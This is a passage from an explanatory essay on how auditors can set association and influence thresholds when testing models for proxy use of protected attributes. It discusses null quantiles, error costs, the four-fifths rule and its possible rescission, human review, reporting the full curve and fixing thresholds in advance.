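An auditor could set ε at a high quantile of the null distribution, such as the value that 99.9% of associations between unrelated variables fall below. The auditor then doesn't have to judge what counts as strong, and the threshold adjusts for quantities with many categories. But, like a significance test, this threshold lets weaker associations pass as the number of cases grows. For squared correlation, the 99.9% quantile is 0.053 with 200 cases and 0.0011 with 10,000.

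A quantile of the null distribution is more useful as a lower limit on ε. If the quantile is above the value the auditor wants to use, the audit needs more cases.

For influence, the null distribution is often trivial, because replacing a quantity that the program never uses changes nothing. In a neural network, researchers can use random components for comparison, but the random features that Tiwari and colleagues removed from Gemma were mostly inactive, so they give a low threshold. Random changes similar in size to the one being tested would give a stricter δ. The effect does not depend on size alone. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the truth probe took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, while removing the 16 that also ranked highly by gradient took away only 5.7% but flipped more answers.

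### Known inputs and inserted proxies

Yeom and colleagues suggest comparing a proposed δ with the influence of the model's individual inputs. Suppose that in a lender's model, income has an influence of 0.30 and the day of the week someone applied has an influence of 0.002. A δ of 0.2 would exclude any quantity less than two-thirds as influential as income, while a δ of 0.001 would include quantities less influential than the day of the week.

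The comparison makes the number easier to understand, but it relies on influences measured in the model being audited. If that model's terms largely cancel each other, as in the crime-rate regression, an auditor who used their influences as a guide might set δ far too high.

The auditor can also insert a proxy deliberately and check whether the search finds it. Datta and colleagues did this with a predictor of students' alcohol use and set both thresholds at 0.01 for the repair. Because the inserted proxy was perfect, the experiment doesn't show where to set ε between 0.01 and 1. To choose a value in that range, the auditor should insert weakened copies of Z. If Z is evenly split, a copy that matches it 80% of the time has a normalized mutual information of 0.16. This falls to 0.063 for a 70% match and 0.015 for a 60% match. If the people responsible for the model agree that a 70% match should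 count as a proxy, ε has to be at most 0.06.

This turns the choice of ε into a question that people without statistical training can answer, although they still have to answer it.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

If the auditor can estimate the costs of both kinds of error, the best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose people reviewed all 1,000 influential parts of a similar model and judged 20 objectionable. A false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time. The table applies four thresholds to those 1,000 parts, for two possible costs of a miss.

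| ε | Objectionable parts missed | Harmless parts reported | Total cost if a miss costs $50,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 200 | $450,000 | $410,000 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 60 | $270,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 10 | $320,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 1 | $602,000 | $122,000 |

The best of the four is 0.02 if a miss costs $50,000 and 0.05 if it costs $10,000. The same reasoning applies to a single part. Reporting it is worthwhile if the chance that it is objectionable exceeds

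cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 4% for the higher cost of a miss and 17% for the lower one.

The method makes the trade-off explicit, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Few auditors will have a complete review of a similar model, and the harm of, say, revealing a pregnancy to someone's family is difficult to quantify. A company that counted only its own costs would also set the thresholds too high, because it pays for false alarms while its customers suffer much of the harm from misses.

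### The four-fifths rule

A public authority can also set a threshold for everyone. A well-known example is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) states that federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

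The 80% figure is not a strict cutoff. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. For example, with 100 applicants in each group, hiring five from one and four from the other gives a ratio of 0.8, and one fewer hire from the second group lowers it to 0.6.

A fixed public threshold is predictable and makes results from different employers comparable. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive and arithmetically simple, but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The rule also doesn't correspond to any single value of ε. For two equal-sized groups, selection rates of 100% and 80% give a squared correlation of 0.11 between group and outcome. Rates of 50% and 40% give 0.010, and rates of 5% and 4% give 0.0006, although the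 ratio of the rates is 0.8 in all three cases.

The rule also tests only the association between the group and the final outcome. The masked retailer would pass with a ratio of 1 when half of all customers are highly engaged. Yeom and colleagues describe a police department that tries to repair a racially biased model by arbitrarily lowering some people's risk scores until the group averages match. The model is still unfair to the people whose scores the department did not lower. Yeom and colleagues note that this is why the US Supreme Court does not accept equal group outcomes as a complete defense.

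The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On October 16, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its guidelines, probably including the guidance on adverse impact (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The EEOC planned for the rescission to take effect in January 2027, but *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) describes such dates as aspirational. The Labor Department has already rescinded its own version of the guidelines, effective October 26, 2026. The EEOC's version stays in force until the final rule takes effect.

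Rescission would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so applicants could still sue under it over practices that disproportionately exclude a group, and courts might still find the guidelines persuasive. But an auditor who had justified a threshold only by citing the four-fifths rule would need another reason.

### Human judgment of each case

An auditor can set the thresholds low if people will judge each reported part, as they do in Datta and colleagues' method. In one of their examples, a credit card company wants to target its advertising without using people's health status. Datta and colleagues considered a test for an income of at most $33,315 justifiable, but were concerned about a branch that gave negative results to people with more children. They judged the two differently because of what each part measures and why the company might need it, which no value of ε or δ can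 capture.

Datta and colleagues expect the reviewers to be compliance teams with legal, ethical and technical expertise. They suggest that reviewers start with the parts with high values on both measures. The thresholds then mainly determine the order in which reviewers work and where they stop.

Reviewers may disagree, and may become less careful as the list gets longer. Those who work for the company may also be reluctant to condemn a profitable part. Having two people judge a sample of cases independently would show how consistent the judgments are. The approach is harder to apply to neural networks, where a reported part may be a list of weights that nobody can easily interpret.

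### Published advice on values

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05 in linear regression. A squared correlation of 0.05 is a correlation of about 0.22, which they consider too large to ignore. Influence also scales with the square of a component's coefficients, so a component with an influence of 0.05 has a standard deviation about 22% of the output's.

This advice sets an upper limit based on a judgment about size, not on an estimate of how many proxies a threshold of 0.05 would miss. It also applies to the measures that Yeom and colleagues use, and the conversion table shows how much the choice of measure matters. The proxy for marital status that Datta and colleagues call relatively strong has a normalized mutual information of 0.1. For evenly split yes/no variables, that would correspond to a squared correlation of 0.24, almost five times the limit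 that Yeom and colleagues recommend.

Datta and colleagues don't recommend particular thresholds and call the choice a normative judgment. They compare it to choosing the parameter that balances privacy against usefulness in differential privacy, a method that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

The choice of thresholds is normative, but some values are easier to defend than others. An ε below the level of chance matches would flag quantities that match only by accident, and an ε above the highest value any quantity of interest can reach would flag nothing. Between those limits, the auditor has to explain which proxies the chosen values would let through.

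### Reporting the whole curve

An auditor can avoid relying on a single pair of thresholds by reporting, for each ε, the largest influence of any part whose association is at least ε. For the two models in the running example, the results are:

| Association threshold | Largest influence in U AND V | Largest influence in U XOR V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.03 and up to 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
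| Above 0.16 | No part qualifies | No part qualifies |

Readers can find the verdict for their own thresholds by checking whether the influence at their ε reaches their δ. The curve never rises as ε increases, because fewer parts meet a stricter threshold. The XOR model's influence is higher than the AND model's at every ε up to 0.16, so any thresholds that flag the AND model also flag the XOR model. When two models' curves cross, the thresholds determine which model looks worse.

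The study of Chicago's risk scores shows why the curve is worth reporting. With δ at 0.05, the imitation model has proxy use of race if ε is 0.03 and none if ε is 0.05, while the results for 0.04 are inconclusive. These thresholds correspond to correlations of only 0.17 to 0.22, so an auditor who reported a single verdict would hide how close the result was. Computing the curve for a linear model takes little time, since each run of the search took Yeom and colleagues less than a second.

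The curve shows only the most influential part at each level, not how many others come close to it. It is also the result of a search, so the auditor should compute the final version from confirmation data, using parts chosen beforehand. A regulator who has to approve or reject a model still needs a point on the curve at which to reject it.

### Fixing the thresholds in advance

An auditor who chooses ε after seeing the confirmation data can get almost any verdict. Suppose the confidence interval for an association runs from 0.07 to 0.11. The auditor can report a proxy by setting ε at 0.06 or clear the model by setting it at 0.12. Either value might look reasonable to a reader who did not know it was chosen after seeing the data. An auditor who always set ε just below the interval would report an association above the threshold every time, so the interval's 95% guarantee would no longer limit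 false findings.

The auditor should therefore write down the thresholds before opening the confirmation data. If the company and the public might distrust each other's motives, the auditor should also give a dated copy to a third party. The record should include the population and the measures, with the denominator of any normalized measure. It should also include a rule for interpreting an interval that contains the threshold, because otherwise the auditor could choose the more convenient interpretation later.

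The auditor can fix a rule instead of a number. For example, the record could set δ at a tenth of the influence of income, as measured in the search data. The threshold then suits the model but doesn't depend on the confirmation results. If the auditor later decides that the original values were a mistake, the report can give the verdict under both the old and new values.

### Cut-offs in a recent neural-network study

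Tiwari and colleagues choose features by rank instead of by a minimum association or influence. They take the top K features from the probe and gradient rankings, with K ranging from 32 to 1,024, and remove the features that appear in both. Trying several values of K is better than reporting only one, but ranking always selects K features, even if none of them matters.

The result also depends on K, the number of shared features removed. The flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when all 126 were removed. The paper's explanation is that the lowest-ranked features push the answer in the opposite direction and partly cancel the effect. Its main claims cover sets of up to 54 features, where the flip rate was still rising. The explanation is plausible, but a limit based on the shape of the results needs to be checked on new data.

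Their other selection method gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After training, they count 30 features with weights above 0.5. They do not give a separate reason for this cutoff, but it matters little here because they remove only the top 16. They chose 16 to match the size of the other sets, which is a good reason for a comparison but does not show that 16 features are enough to matter.

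A threshold on the average flip rate could also hide large differences between kinds of statement. In a test with 70 statements in each of 12 categories, removing the shared features flipped 8.1% of answers overall, which is below a δ of 0.1. But the rate was above 10% in five categories, including 24.3% for statements about translations between Spanish and English, and zero in two others. An auditor would have to decide whether δ applied to the average or to each category.
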